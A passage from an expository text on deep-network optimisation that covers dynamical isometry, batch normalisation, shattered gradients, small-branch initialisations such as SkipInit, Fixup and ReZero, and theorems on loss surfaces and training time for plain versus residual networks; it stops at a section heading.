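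A network has dynamical isometry if all the singular values of its input-output Jacobian are near one. Small changes to the input then keep roughly the same size as they pass through the network, whatever their direction, and so do gradients during backpropagation. A linear network whose weight matrices are orthogonal, meaning they only rotate or reflect, has this property at any depth because a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal.

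A randomly initialised ReLU layer with a square matrix can't have dynamical isometry, because about half of its units have a slope of zero for any given input, which makes about half of the singular values of its Jacobian zero. A tanh layer with orthogonal weights can come close if its values stay near zero, where tanh is nearly the identity. Several methods for training deep plain networks use this.

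### Batch normalisation without shortcuts

Batch normalisation subtracts the part of the signal that all inputs in a batch share, so it counteracts the convergence of ReLU signals. But in plain networks it makes the gradients grow.

Yang, Pennington and colleagues derived this growth for wide, fully connected networks in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019). Changing the variance of the weights cannot prevent it, because normalisation cancels their scale. Changing the activation cannot prevent it either, if the network settles into a state in which all the examples in a batch are about equally far apart. In their simulations, networks with most common activations settled into such a state.

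For ReLU and large batches, the growth factor is easy to work out. If the input to ReLU has variance 1, the output has a mean square of 1/2 and a squared mean of $1/2\pi$, which leaves a variance of about 0.341. The next normalisation rescales this to 1, so it divides the squared gradient by 0.341 too. ReLU's zero slope for half of the values halves the squared gradient. Together these give

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 - 1/(2\pi)} = \frac{\pi}{\pi - 1} \approx 1.467.$$

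At this rate per layer, gradients at the start of the network are larger than those at the end by these factors:

| Layers | Mean squared gradient | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 990 | 31 |
| 34 | 455,000 | 675 |
| 56 | 2.1 billion | 46,000 |

Yet in 2015 He and colleagues reported gradients with "healthy norms" in their batch-normalised plain networks. Both results can be right if He and colleagues measured networks that had already begun to train. Yang and colleagues found that the gradients became much more uniform after a single training step.

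This happens because multiplying a layer's weights by ten leaves the output of a normalised network unchanged but makes the gradient for those weights ten times smaller. Suppose the weights of an early layer form a vector of length 1 with a gradient of length 100, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first step then has length 10 and is perpendicular to the weights, because changing their length does not affect the loss. The new weight vector is therefore about 10 long and, other things being equal, the next gradient has length 10 instead of 100.

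The gradient now looks ordinary, but the layer learns slowly. Its steps are a tenth of their original size and its weight vector has length 10 instead of 1, so each step turns the vector about a hundredth as much. Yang and colleagues found that the early layers of very deep networks hardly changed during training, and they consider this the main reason such networks fail. Their fully connected ReLU networks could not train on MNIST beyond about 50 layers, whatever the batch size. Shallower networks trained adequately despite large gradient growth at the start.

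It is less clear how much of this applies to the networks in the 2015 experiments, which were convolutional and may have had gradients that grew at a different rate. Yang and colleagues found gradient growth at the start of training in VGG-19, a plain convolutional network with batch normalisation, but after ten epochs the ratio of gradient length to weight length was about equal in all layers. The growth could well contribute to degradation at 34 or 56 layers, but the theory doesn't predict how much higher the final training loss should be.

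### Gradients that resemble noise

Gradients of a good size can still be of little use if they point in unrelated directions for different training examples. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) looked for this in networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. In a 24-layer plain network, the derivatives were what they call "shattered", meaning that they looked like white noise, with no visible relation between neighbours.

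To explain this, they wrote the gradient as a sum over all paths through the network. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is active (has a positive value). The products for different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have correlated gradients only to the extent that the same paths are active for both.

If two inputs each activate half the units in every layer of a plain network, and a quarter of the units are active for both, then going back one layer preserves the variance of each input's gradient but halves the covariance between the two gradients. After $L$ layers, their correlation is $1/2^L$.

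A shortcut adds 1 to the factors by which the variance and covariance change at each block. The variance then doubles and the covariance grows by a factor of 3/2, so the correlation is multiplied by 3/4 at each block. If the residual branches also have batch normalisation, later branches contribute less and less, and the correlation falls only as about $1/\sqrt{L}$.

| Layers or blocks | Plain | Residual, no normalisation | Residual, batch normalisation |
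|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| 20 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.003 | 0.2 |
| 50 | $10^{-15}$ | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.14 |

The correlation between gradients depends heavily on the assumption about active units, which Balduzzi and colleagues found holds on average with batch normalisation. Without it, the two signals become more alike with depth, so more than a quarter of the units are active for both. With the share taken from the ReLU correlation map, two gradients in a 50-layer plain network have a correlation of roughly 0.001 rather than $10^{-15}$. The first column of the table therefore describes plain networks with batch normalisation, like those in which He and colleagues found degradation.

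Shattering matters because training averages the gradients over a batch. If 256 gradients of equal length are uncorrelated, their average is typically a sixteenth as long as each one. Balduzzi and colleagues checked this in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, all with batch normalisation. The average gradient, measured relative to the variation among gradients in a batch, shrank much faster with depth in the plain networks than in the residual ones.

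They point out that their analysis applies only to untrained networks and that shattering should decrease during training. How shattering affects the rest of training was an open question when they wrote. High correlation between gradients also isn't enough for good training, since a purely linear network has identical gradients for all inputs but can only compute linear functions.

### What shortcuts do to signals and gradients

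Number the blocks of a residual network and let $x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$, with no activation after the addition. Substituting each block's output into the next gives

$$x_L = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F_i(x_i).$$

Any later signal is thus an earlier signal plus a sum of branch outputs, whereas in a plain network it is the result of a long chain of multiplications and activations. Differentiating the loss gives

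$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_l} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_L}\left(I + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F_i(x_i)\right).$$

The identity matrix is the same direct term as in the two-block formula, and it appears with any number of blocks. The gradient can vanish only if the second term cancels the direct term, which is unlikely to happen for all the examples in a batch.

But the formula doesn't stop the second term from becoming huge. With the usual initialisation, a branch's output has the same variance as its input and is uncorrelated with it. The variance therefore doubles in every block:

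$$\operatorname{Var}(x_{l+1}) = \operatorname{Var}(x_l) + \operatorname{Var}(F_l(x_l)) = 2\operatorname{Var}(x_l).$$

Without normalisation, signal variance would grow about 65,000-fold across the 16 blocks of a 34-layer ResNet, and by a factor of $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ across the 54 blocks of a 110-layer ResNet.

Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, proved that such growth forces some gradients to be large. In a ReLU network without biases or normalisation, doubling a block's input doubles the network's output. For the usual classification loss $\ell$, they used this property to show that

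$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_l}\right\rVert \ge \frac{\ell - H(p)}{\lVert x_l\rVert},$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. With ten classes, $H(p)$ is at most 2.3. If the outputs are so large that the loss starts at 1,000, and the input to an early block has length 1, the gradient there has a length of at least 997.

Shortcuts alone can make training slower. *ReZero is All You Need* (2020) reports that without normalisation, a fully connected residual network fitted its training data more slowly than a plain one. Yu and Tomasi's residual networks also had no normalisation, but their branches started with much smaller weights.

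Dividing each block's output by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps the variance constant but also shrinks the direct path. After 50 blocks, the original signal on that path has been multiplied by $2^{-25}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. In the analysis by Balduzzi and colleagues, the gradient correlation is still multiplied by 3/4 at each block, because the division reduces variance and covariance by the same factor.

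Batch normalisation on the branches works better. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, showed why with a short calculation. Suppose that each branch normalises its input and therefore produces an output of variance 1, and that the signal entering the first block also has variance 1. The signal entering block $l$ has then collected $l$ units of variance, and the block adds one more. Its branch contributes a share of

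$$\frac{1}{l+1}$$

to the variance of the block's output. That is a half in the first block, about 9 per cent in the tenth and 2 per cent in the fiftieth. Most blocks in a deep network thus start close to the identity, and after 50 blocks the variance is 51 instead of $10^{15}$.

With shortcuts, normalisation also slows the growth of the gradients. It divides both the signal entering the branch of block $l$ and the gradient coming back through that branch by about $\sqrt{l}$. In the analysis by Balduzzi and colleagues, the variance of the gradient then grows in proportion to the number of blocks, or about 50-fold over 50 blocks. In a plain network with batch normalisation, it grows by a factor of 1.467 per layer, or about 200 million-fold over 50 layers.

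Batch normalisation makes gradients explode in a plain network but stabilises a residual one. When He and colleagues added shortcuts to their batch-normalised plain networks, the resulting networks behaved very differently before training from networks with only shortcuts or only batch normalisation.

### Starting with small branches

If normalisation helps because it shrinks the branches, shrinking them directly should help too. De and Smith tested this with SkipInit, which removes normalisation and multiplies each branch by a trainable number $\alpha$:

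$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \alpha_l F_l(x_l).$$

Residual networks of 16, 100 and 1,000 layers were trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The search for each design covered learning rates from about 0.001 to 4, with seven runs at each rate. The table gives the lowest training losses, excluding the weight-decay penalty. $d$ is the number of blocks, and a dash means that training failed.

| Network | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
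|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| $\alpha$ starts at 1 | 0.004 | – | – |
| $\alpha$ starts at $1/\sqrt{d}$ | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| $\alpha$ starts at 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Blocks divided by $\sqrt{2}$ | 0.013 | 0.066 | – |

The three rows with $\alpha$ use the same architecture with different starting values. At 100 layers, its optimal loss is at most about 0.001, since training reached that level from two of the starting values. With $\alpha = 1$, accuracy never moved from its initial level at any learning rate. The difference is therefore entirely an optimisation gap, and the analysis of the untrained network correctly predicted which starting value would fail.

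The last row confirms that controlling the signal's size is not enough to prevent degradation, even in a network with shortcuts. With blocks divided by $\sqrt{2}$, the training loss rose from 0.013 at 16 layers to 0.066 at 100.

De and Smith also tried batch-normalised networks in which the branches did not start small. They did this, for example, by dividing each block's output by $\sqrt{2}$ or by putting a normalisation layer on the shortcut. None of these networks trained at 1,000 layers, but at 100 layers the one that divided by $\sqrt{2}$ reached 94.6 per cent test accuracy, almost the same as the standard network's 94.7. In networks with normalisation, small branches seem to be necessary only at extreme depths.

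Batch normalisation can help even without larger learning rates, which have been proposed as the main reason it works. De and Smith found that 16-layer networks with and without it had similar best learning rates for small batches, well below the largest stable ones, yet the normalised networks reached lower training losses. Larger learning rates did help with large batches. In a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, SkipInit nearly matched batch normalisation at a batch size of 256, with 74.9 per cent top-1 accuracy against 75.0, but fell behind at 4,096, with 70.8 against 74.9. Good initialisation therefore does not replace everything normalisation does during training.

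Zhang, Dauphin and Ma concluded that branches should be small by considering how much a training step changes the network's output. The updates to different branches tend to push the output in similar directions, so their effects add up. With $L$ branches, the update to each one should change the output by only about $\eta/L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

Take a branch that multiplies a number $x$ by two weights, $F(x) = a_2 a_1 x$, with $a_2 = 0$ at the start. The gradient for $a_2$ is proportional to $a_1 x$, so a step changes $a_2$ by about $\eta a_1 x$ and changes the branch's output by about $\eta (a_1 x)^2$. For this to equal $\eta/L$ when $x$ is about 1, $a_1$ has to be $1/\sqrt{L}$. In a branch with $m$ layers, the same reasoning gives a factor of

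$$L^{-1/(2m-2)}$$

for every layer except the last, which starts at zero. For 54 two-layer branches, the factor is 0.136. This is the core of Fixup, which also adds a trainable multiplier to each branch and trainable biases before its layers.

Zhang, Dauphin and Ma found that Fixup matched batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 at the same learning rate, in networks of up to 10,000 layers. They trained each network for one epoch to limit computation, so the result shows that these networks start learning quickly, but not what loss they would eventually reach. Zhang, Dauphin and Ma considered the scaling factor essential, but De and Smith found that initialising the last layer of each branch to zero was enough by itself at ordinary batch sizes.

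ReZero also multiplies each branch by a trainable factor that starts at zero. At initialisation every block is therefore the identity, so the Jacobian of the whole stack is the identity matrix and the stack has perfect dynamical isometry. In one comparison of deep fully connected ReLU networks, ReZero fitted the training data 7 to 15 times faster than plain networks, networks with only shortcuts, and networks with only layer normalisation. A 10,000-layer version also fitted its training set.

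Small branches also reduce the loss of gradient correlation. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed blocks that compute

$$\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{L}}\;x + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{L}}\;W\,\text{ReLU}(x).$$

In this model, the correlation between two gradients is $(1 - 1/(2L))^L$, which approaches about 0.61 as the depth $L$ grows. However, each block contributes less as the network gets deeper.

De and Smith compare SkipInit with the orthogonal initialisation of plain tanh networks, in which each layer also starts by passing its input on almost undistorted, apart from a rotation or reflection. This suggests that the benefit comes from starting with a nearly linear, well-conditioned network. Shortcuts make this easy to arrange, but some plain networks can also start this way.

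### From the starting weights to the final loss

Good signal and gradient propagation before training doesn't guarantee a low final loss. One example is the ReLU network with one unit per layer whose mean squared error could never fall below 1/6. If its weights are 1 and its first bias is large enough, each hidden layer passes its signal on intact and the Jacobian is exactly 1 at any depth, but the limit of 1/6 remains. The optimal loss depends on the best network an architecture can represent, so an average over random weights, which describes typical networks, doesn't determine it.

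A flawed initialisation does not always prevent training, as Yang and colleagues showed with their shallower batch-normalised networks. The first few steps can change the size of the gradients by orders of magnitude. Predicting the final loss requires some control over the Jacobian at the weights training passes through, and two papers from 2026 attempt this.

Both use an idea that is easiest to see for a single training example with squared loss $\tfrac12\lVert e\rVert^2$, where $e$ is the error of the output. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights. The gradient is $J^\top e$, and its squared length is at least $\lambda\lVert e\rVert^2$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $JJ^\top$. Therefore

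$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\lVert\text{gradient}\rVert^2}{2\lambda}.$$

If the gradient has length 0.01 and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is at most 0.00005. If $\lambda$ is one millionth, the same gradient only guarantees a loss of at most 50, so training could stall far from a solution.

Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, bounds the loss using the gradient and the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a "structure matrix" that depends on the architecture, and analyzes how depth and shortcuts affect this matrix. The analysis assumes a finite set of possible inputs and a loss from the Fenchel–Young family, which includes squared error and the usual classification loss. Gradients from different examples can also partly cancel, and Qi's convergence theorem for stochastic gradient descent includes a separate factor for the correlation between gradients.

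A follow-up, *Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality* (Qi, 2026), extends the argument to a wider range of losses. It requires the loss to stay within certain growth limits over the weights that training explores, and it sets the gradient to zero wherever the loss has a kink. Qi argues that shortcuts, random initialisation and a large number of weights help control the extreme eigenvalues. The theory also includes a "model capacity risk", an error that no optimiser can remove, whose role is much like that of the optimal loss. Experiments on six datasets with convolutional, residual and Transformer networks were consistent with the predictions.

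How tight these bounds are depends on the eigenvalues at the weights that training reaches. A small gradient implies a loss close to the best attainable if shortcuts keep the smallest eigenvalue well above zero throughout training. If that eigenvalue falls close to zero during training, the conditioning of the untrained network can't be used to predict the final loss.

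## Theorems about loss surfaces and training time

The loss surface, the graph of the training loss over all settings of the weights, affects whether training stops at a bad point or approaches a good one too slowly.

A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. It is a local minimum if no nearby setting has a lower loss, and a global minimum if no setting anywhere does. It is a saddle if some nearby settings have a lower loss and others a higher one. A plateau is a region where the gradient is close to zero, whether or not it contains a stationary point.

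The smallest example has two weights and the loss

$$F = \tfrac12(w_1w_2 + 1)^2,$$

which is zero wherever $w_1w_2 = -1$. The point $(0, 0)$ is stationary with a loss of ½. Moving away from it with $w_1 = w_2$ raises the loss and moving away with $w_1 = -w_2$ lowers it, so it is a saddle. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, points out that gradient descent with small steps converges to this saddle from any start with two equal positive weights, because its steps keep them equal. A random start avoids this, since any difference between the weights grows.

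### Twenty weights in a row

Deep networks can train very slowly, as in Sun's example of a network with one weight per layer. With 20 layers, it computes $f(x) = w_1w_2\cdots w_{20}\,x$. Each weight's gradient contains the product of the other 19 weights, which is $0.5^{19}$, or about two millionths, if every weight starts at 0.5. If each factor is instead $1 + w_i$ and every $w_i$ starts at 0, the product of the other 19 factors is 1.

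Like Yu and Tomasi's plain and residual networks, the two versions differ only in where training starts. For the squared loss on one example with input 1 and target 2, and a learning rate of 0.01, these are the approximate numbers of steps until the loss falls below 0.001:

| Layers | Product of the other weights at 0.5 | Steps from 0.5 | Steps from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 1,600 | 12 |
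| 20 | 0.000002 | 730,000 | 5 |
| 30 | 0.000000002 | 480 million | 3 |

When the weights start at 0.5, nearly all the training time goes into the first small increases. Depth helps when they start at 1, because a small change in every weight has a larger combined effect when there are more weights.

The usual random start has the same problem as starting every weight at 0.5. If the weights are independent normal numbers with variance 1, the product of 19 of them typically has a magnitude of about six millionths.

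Shamir turned this into a theorem about training time. The loss is a function of the product of $k$ weights, and each weight's initial value comes from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, such as a normal or uniform one. The loss has to increase strictly with the product from −½ upwards and be lowest at a product below −½, as it is when the target is −1. The theorem also holds with the signs reversed. Under these conditions, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in $k$, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in $k$ to come within a fixed distance of the optimal loss. This holds even if the learning rate grows exponentially with $k$, up to a certain rate.

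The hard part of the proof is showing that the gradient stays tiny in a whole region around the initialization, so that training can't quickly reach points where the gradient is larger. Shamir also proved a nearly matching upper bound for the squared loss. Under slightly different conditions on the initialization, a number of steps roughly exponential in $k$ is enough to bring the loss as close to zero as desired. Training in this model is therefore slow but doesn't get stuck, as He and colleagues conjectured for their deep plain networks.

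Training can still be slow when the weights start near the identity. Shamir proved the same exponential lower bound for weights that all start close to 1, if the target requires a negative product. All the weights shrink together at first. Once they are somewhat below 1, their product is tiny, and they move slowly towards zero until one of them changes sign. The advantage shown in the last column of the table therefore depends on the target, since weights that start near 1 can easily reach a product of 2 but not a product of −1.

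When the layers are matrices instead of single weights, training time doesn't always grow exponentially with depth. Unlike a single number going from 1 to −1, a matrix can get from $I$ to $-I$ without passing through zero. Shamir trained products of two to eight 25-by-25 matrices to equal $-I$, with 50 runs per setting and up to a billion steps per run. The time grew exponentially with depth under the usual random initialization and when the matrices started extremely close to the identity, but not when they started near the identity with somewhat larger random perturbations. In further tests with other loss functions, he found that exponential times were "not particularly common".

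The theorem thus corresponds only partly to the conjecture about slow convergence. It covers networks with one unit per layer, no activation function and no normalisation, whereas the networks in the 2015 experiments had thousands of units per layer.

### Linear networks have no bad local minima

A deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix can, but its loss surface is much more complicated. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi (2016) proved that with the squared loss, for any depth and widths, every local minimum of such a network is a global minimum and every other stationary point is a saddle.

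Lu and Kawaguchi simplified the proof in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) by showing that each local minimum of the deep network corresponds to a local minimum of the shallow one. In *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017), Laurent and von Brecht extended the result to every convex, differentiable loss, if all hidden layers are at least as wide as the input or all are at least as wide as the output. If the loss has kinks, bad local minima can appear.

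Depth does make saddles harder to escape. A negative eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, means that the surface curves downwards in some direction. Kawaguchi showed that in linear networks with one hidden layer every saddle has such a direction, but that deeper linear networks also have saddles without one. For example, the Hessian of $\tfrac12(w_1w_2+1)^2$ at zero has the eigenvalues 1 and −1, but all the second derivatives of $\tfrac12(w_1w_2w_3+1)^2$ vanish there. With 20 weights, the first nonzero derivative at zero is of order 20. If all 20 weights equal 0.1, their product is $10^{-20}$, so the loss is almost the same as at zero.

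Shortcuts keep a linear network away from these saddles. In *Identity Matters in Deep Learning* (2016), Hardt and Ma studied products of the form $(I + A_L)\cdots(I + A_1)$. They proved that every stationary point is a global minimum as long as each $A_l$ shortens every nonzero vector. If the matrices are single numbers, this condition puts each factor $1 + a_l$ strictly between 0 and 2. The product of the other factors is then never zero, so the gradient can vanish only if the error does. They also proved that any matrix with a positive determinant can be written as such a product, with $A_l$ of size proportional to $1/L$. For these targets, a deep enough network therefore has a solution that satisfies the condition above.

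But this region includes the slow start from the table. A weight of 0.5 satisfies the condition, since it is $1 + a$ with $a = -0.5$, but its gradient at 20 layers is only about two millionths of the error. Ruling out bad stationary points therefore gives no useful upper limit on training time.

### Residual networks compared with linear models

Nonlinear plain networks have bad local minima. *Depth with nonlinearity creates no bad local minima in ResNets* (Kawaguchi and Bengio, 2019) gives a simple example. Suppose every hidden ReLU unit receives a negative value on every training example. All the units then output zero, and they still output zero after a small change in the weights. The loss is therefore constant near these weights, so they are a local minimum even if an output of zero fits the data badly.

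A shortcut gives the network something to fall back on. In *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?* (2018), Shamir considered networks of the form

$$f(x) = w^\top\big(x + V z_\theta(x)\big),$$

where $z_\theta$ can be any network, of any depth, and $w$ and $V$ are a trainable vector and matrix. He proved that every local minimum has a loss no higher than that of the best linear model of $x$. The loss has to be convex and twice differentiable in the network's output, and it must satisfy some smoothness conditions. The data can be anything.

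The main step of the argument is short. Let $d_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example $i$. At a stationary point with $w \neq 0$, the equation for $V$ gives $\sum_i d_i z_\theta(x_i) = 0$. The equation for $w$ is

$$\sum_i d_i\big(x_i + V z_\theta(x_i)\big) = 0,$$

and subtracting the first from it leaves $\sum_i d_i x_i = 0$. The remaining error is thus unrelated to $x$ and to $z_\theta(x)$, and for a convex loss this means that no linear combination of the two could do better. In a plain network, which lacks the term $x$, the second equation never yields a condition on $x$.

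Kawaguchi and Bengio extended the result to networks with several outputs, which classification needs, and dropped the smoothness conditions. They require a convex, differentiable loss and no more outputs than entries in $x$ or in $z_\theta(x)$. At every local minimum, the training loss is exactly

$$\inf_{R_1, R_2}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(y_i,\; R_1x_i + R_2z_\theta(x_i)\big).$$

The lowest loss a linear model can reach using both the original features $x$ and the features the residual branch has learned is no higher than the lowest loss it can reach using $x$ alone.

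The paper's title suggests a stronger result than this. The formula holds $\theta$ fixed, so it guarantees the best use of the learned features but not that these features are useful. Take the three training examples from the discussion of narrow networks, with targets 1, 0 and 1 at the inputs −1, 0 and 1. A residual block with one hidden ReLU unit can fit them exactly. But if the unit's input is negative on all three examples, the unit outputs zero and the network is left with the best straight line, which predicts ⅔ everywhere and has a mean squared error of 2/9. The theorem allows this local minimum, even though its loss is higher than the plain network's optimal loss of 1/6 with one hidden unit.

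Kawaguchi and Bengio allow $x$ to be any fixed features, not just the raw input. The most relevant case for degradation is when $x$ is the last hidden layer of a trained shallow network. If we freeze that network and train a residual branch on top of it, every local minimum is at least as good as the shallow network. This guarantee no longer holds when the early layers train too, since they can end up with worse features than the shallow network had.

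On raw pixels, the guarantee is too weak to be relevant to the 2015 experiments. The best linear model of CIFAR-10 images does far worse than all the plain networks with 20 to 56 layers, including the degraded ones.

There are two further gaps. First, the weights may grow forever without approaching any local minimum, and Shamir warns that a point far from the origin can be almost stationary and still have a poor loss. For a modified architecture, he proved that stochastic gradient descent does at least about as well as the best linear model. Second, the matrix $V$ has to be unconstrained, whereas a convolution reuses the same few weights at every position.

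### Chains of residual blocks

The argument so far concerns a single shortcut that leads straight to the output layer. A real residual network has a chain of shortcuts, and one can't simply apply the argument block by block, because a good solution can pass through a representation that is worse for linear prediction than the input. *Are deep ResNets provably better than linear predictors?* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2019) shows this with three training examples and two blocks that together fit them perfectly. The best straight line through the raw inputs has a mean squared error of 0.32. This error rises to 0.38 after the first block and falls to zero after the second.

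Their theorem for chains needs two conditions. First, the last block's outputs must vary in every direction, which is a mild requirement if the loss is strictly convex. Second, the input matrices of the second and later blocks must all map at least one common direction of the input space to zero. Under these conditions, every stationary point where the loss is twice differentiable either has a loss no higher than the best linear model's or has a direction of negative curvature, along which training can escape.

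If each block has a single hidden unit, the second condition holds for depths up to the number of inputs. In an ordinary residual network it usually fails, because a single block takes every channel as input. Yun and colleagues conjecture that stationary points are good in that case too.

They also have a bound that needs neither condition. Suppose that branch $l$ changes its output by at most $\rho_l$ times any change in its input, and outputs zero for a zero input. For a convex loss with slope at most $\mu$, the loss at a stationary point exceeds the best linear loss by at most

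$$\mu\,\lVert t\rVert\,\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{L}(1+\rho_l) - 1\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert,$$

where $t$ holds the weights of the best linear model. With $\rho_l = 0.1/L$, the bracket is below 0.106 at any depth. With $\rho_l = 0.1$ in each of 50 blocks, it is about 116. Small branches, which make signals and gradients behave well before training, therefore also limit how bad a stationary point can be, provided that they are still small when training gets there.

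In one example, they fit six points with a plain network and a residual network, each with one hidden ReLU unit. They find that no local minimum of the plain network beats the best straight line, while the residual network has one that does. With the labels −1, 0, 3, 2, 5 and 6 at the inputs 0 to 5, the line has a mean squared error of 0.533, and the residual network can get to 0.518 or lower. Although they state the result in terms of local minima, their proof bounds the plain network's loss at every setting of its weights, so its optimal loss is 0.533. The example therefore shows a difference in what the two networks can represent and is not evidence about how hard they are to train.

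### Shortcuts that remove bad stationary points

Two results from 2026 separate representation from optimisation more cleanly, though only for networks with one hidden layer.

Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, studied networks that sort points on a line into two classes. They ask for the smallest weights, measured by half the sum of squares, with which the network gives every point an output of at least 1 on the correct side of zero. The shortcut adds a term $a_0x + b_0$, which doesn't count towards the size. If the labels switch at least three times along the line (and, when the hidden biases count too, the outer groups of points lie on either side of zero), the shortcut leaves the set of optimal functions unchanged. With it, however, every stationary point of the problem is globally optimal. (Because the problem has constraints,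 "stationary" here means a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, one where no small permitted change gives a first-order improvement.)

Without the shortcut this is false, and four points are enough to show it:

| Input | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The best function joins the points with straight lines of slope −2, 1 and −2. When each unit's input and output weights are equal in size, half the sum of the squared weights equals the total absolute change in slope, so this function has a penalty of 3 + 3 = 6. A network with four hidden units and no shortcut can also settle at a penalty of 11. Its function passes through the same four points but has two more bends, one at or to the left of −2 and one at or to the right of 2. These bends add 5 to the penalty wherever they are in those ranges, so the network is on a plateau. A second plateau has a penalty of 7.

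The shortcut removes these plateaus because $\text{ReLU}(z)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-z)$ differ by exactly $z$. Reversing the direction in which a unit is active therefore changes the function only by a straight line, which the shortcut can absorb without penalty. This creates directions in which the weights can shrink.

Drabik and colleagues also trained such networks with Adam on a logistic loss with a small penalty on the weights. Among the runs that classified every point correctly, those with a shortcut consistently came close to the global minimum. The best of those without one did too, but their average final loss was typically well above the minimum.

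The optimal functions are the same with and without the shortcut, so this difference is due to optimisation. However, the solutions with costs of 11, 7 and 6 differ in the size of their weights and all fit the four points equally well, so the counterexample doesn't involve a higher training error.

Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) study the loss itself in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*. A student network learns to imitate a teacher network, which produces the labels. Both have one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases. The loss is the squared error averaged over normally distributed inputs, as if there were unlimited data. A student at least as wide as the teacher can copy it, so its optimal loss is zero, and any loss at a local minimum is optimisation gap.

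Without a shortcut, a student network can have a bad local minimum at every width from three upwards. This happens when the teacher has two inputs and three hidden units whose weight vectors point in the directions 0°, 150° and 240°. Extra units don't remove the minimum, because a wider student can split one unit of the bad solution into several that point the same way. Adding a trainable linear shortcut removes these minima. More generally, if the teacher's output weights are positive and its weight vectors lie in a plane, every local minimum with non-negative student output weights has zero loss.

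The reason lies in the split of ReLU into $\tfrac12|t|$ and $\tfrac12t$. The loss of the plain student is the sum of two terms, one for the absolute-value parts and

$$\tfrac18\Big\lVert \sum_i s_iw_i - \sum_k t_kv_k \Big\rVert^2$$

for the linear parts, where $w_i$ and $v_k$ are the directions of the student's and teacher's units and $s_i$ and $t_k$ their strengths. The plain student has to match both with the same units, and a move that improves one term can worsen the other. A shortcut can make the second term zero whatever the hidden units do.

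A computer has checked the proofs in the language Lean, but they don't carry over to deeper networks. Zimmermann and colleagues call the effect of such a shortcut in those networks an open question. For a finite training set, they could rule out only bad minima that are the lowest point within a fixed distance.

### Very wide networks

Another group of theorems follows gradient descent from a random start all the way to zero loss. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, track the vector $e$ of errors on the $n$ training examples. One step of training changes it to approximately

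$$e_{t+1} = (I - \eta\,G_t)\,e_t.$$

Entry $(i, j)$ of the matrix $G_t$ is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs on examples $i$ and $j$. If the smallest eigenvalue of $G_t$ stays above some $\lambda > 0$ and the learning rate $\eta$ is small enough, every step multiplies the error by at most $1 - \eta\lambda$. In a very wide network, small changes to each weight are enough to change the output, so $G_t$ stays close to its starting value throughout training.

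How wide the network has to be depends on the architecture. For depth $H$, leaving out constants and factors that depend on the data, the sufficient widths are:

| Proof | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, smooth activation | $n^4\,2^{O(H)}$ | $n^4H^2$ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, ReLU | $n^{30}H^{30}\log^2(1/\epsilon)$ | $n^{30}H^{30}\log^2(1/\epsilon)$ |

Here $\epsilon$ is the target loss. All four entries are widths at which a proof works, and none shows that a narrower network would fail. In the first row, the width grows exponentially with depth only for plain networks, which Du and colleagues present as a demonstration of the advantage of residual architectures. The second row, which they quote from concurrent work, has no exponential term for either kind of network. The exponential in the first row therefore reflects one method of proof, or at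 most one class of activations, and isn't enough to explain degradation.

The residual networks in the first row also have branches scaled down by $1/H$, which Du and colleagues say is important for keeping the width polynomial. Because they compare plain networks with residual networks that have small branches, their results do not isolate the effect of the shortcut.

None of these widths is practical. With 50,000 examples and 50 layers, $n^4H^2$ is about $10^{22}$ and $n^{30}H^{30}$ is about $10^{192}$. If $2^{O(H)}$ were simply $2^H$, the polynomial bound for plain networks would be smaller than the exponential one only beyond roughly 700 layers. Kawaguchi and Huang (2019) lowered the requirement to realistic sizes in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*. They proved that the total number of weights has to grow only in proportion to the number of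 examples, and that slower growth would not suffice, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Under the assumptions of the first two proofs, plain networks of every depth reach zero loss, so degradation doesn't occur. The theorems show that sufficient width can overcome the difficulty of training deeper networks, but they don't explain why that difficulty arises at ordinary widths.

### Singularities and pictures of the surface

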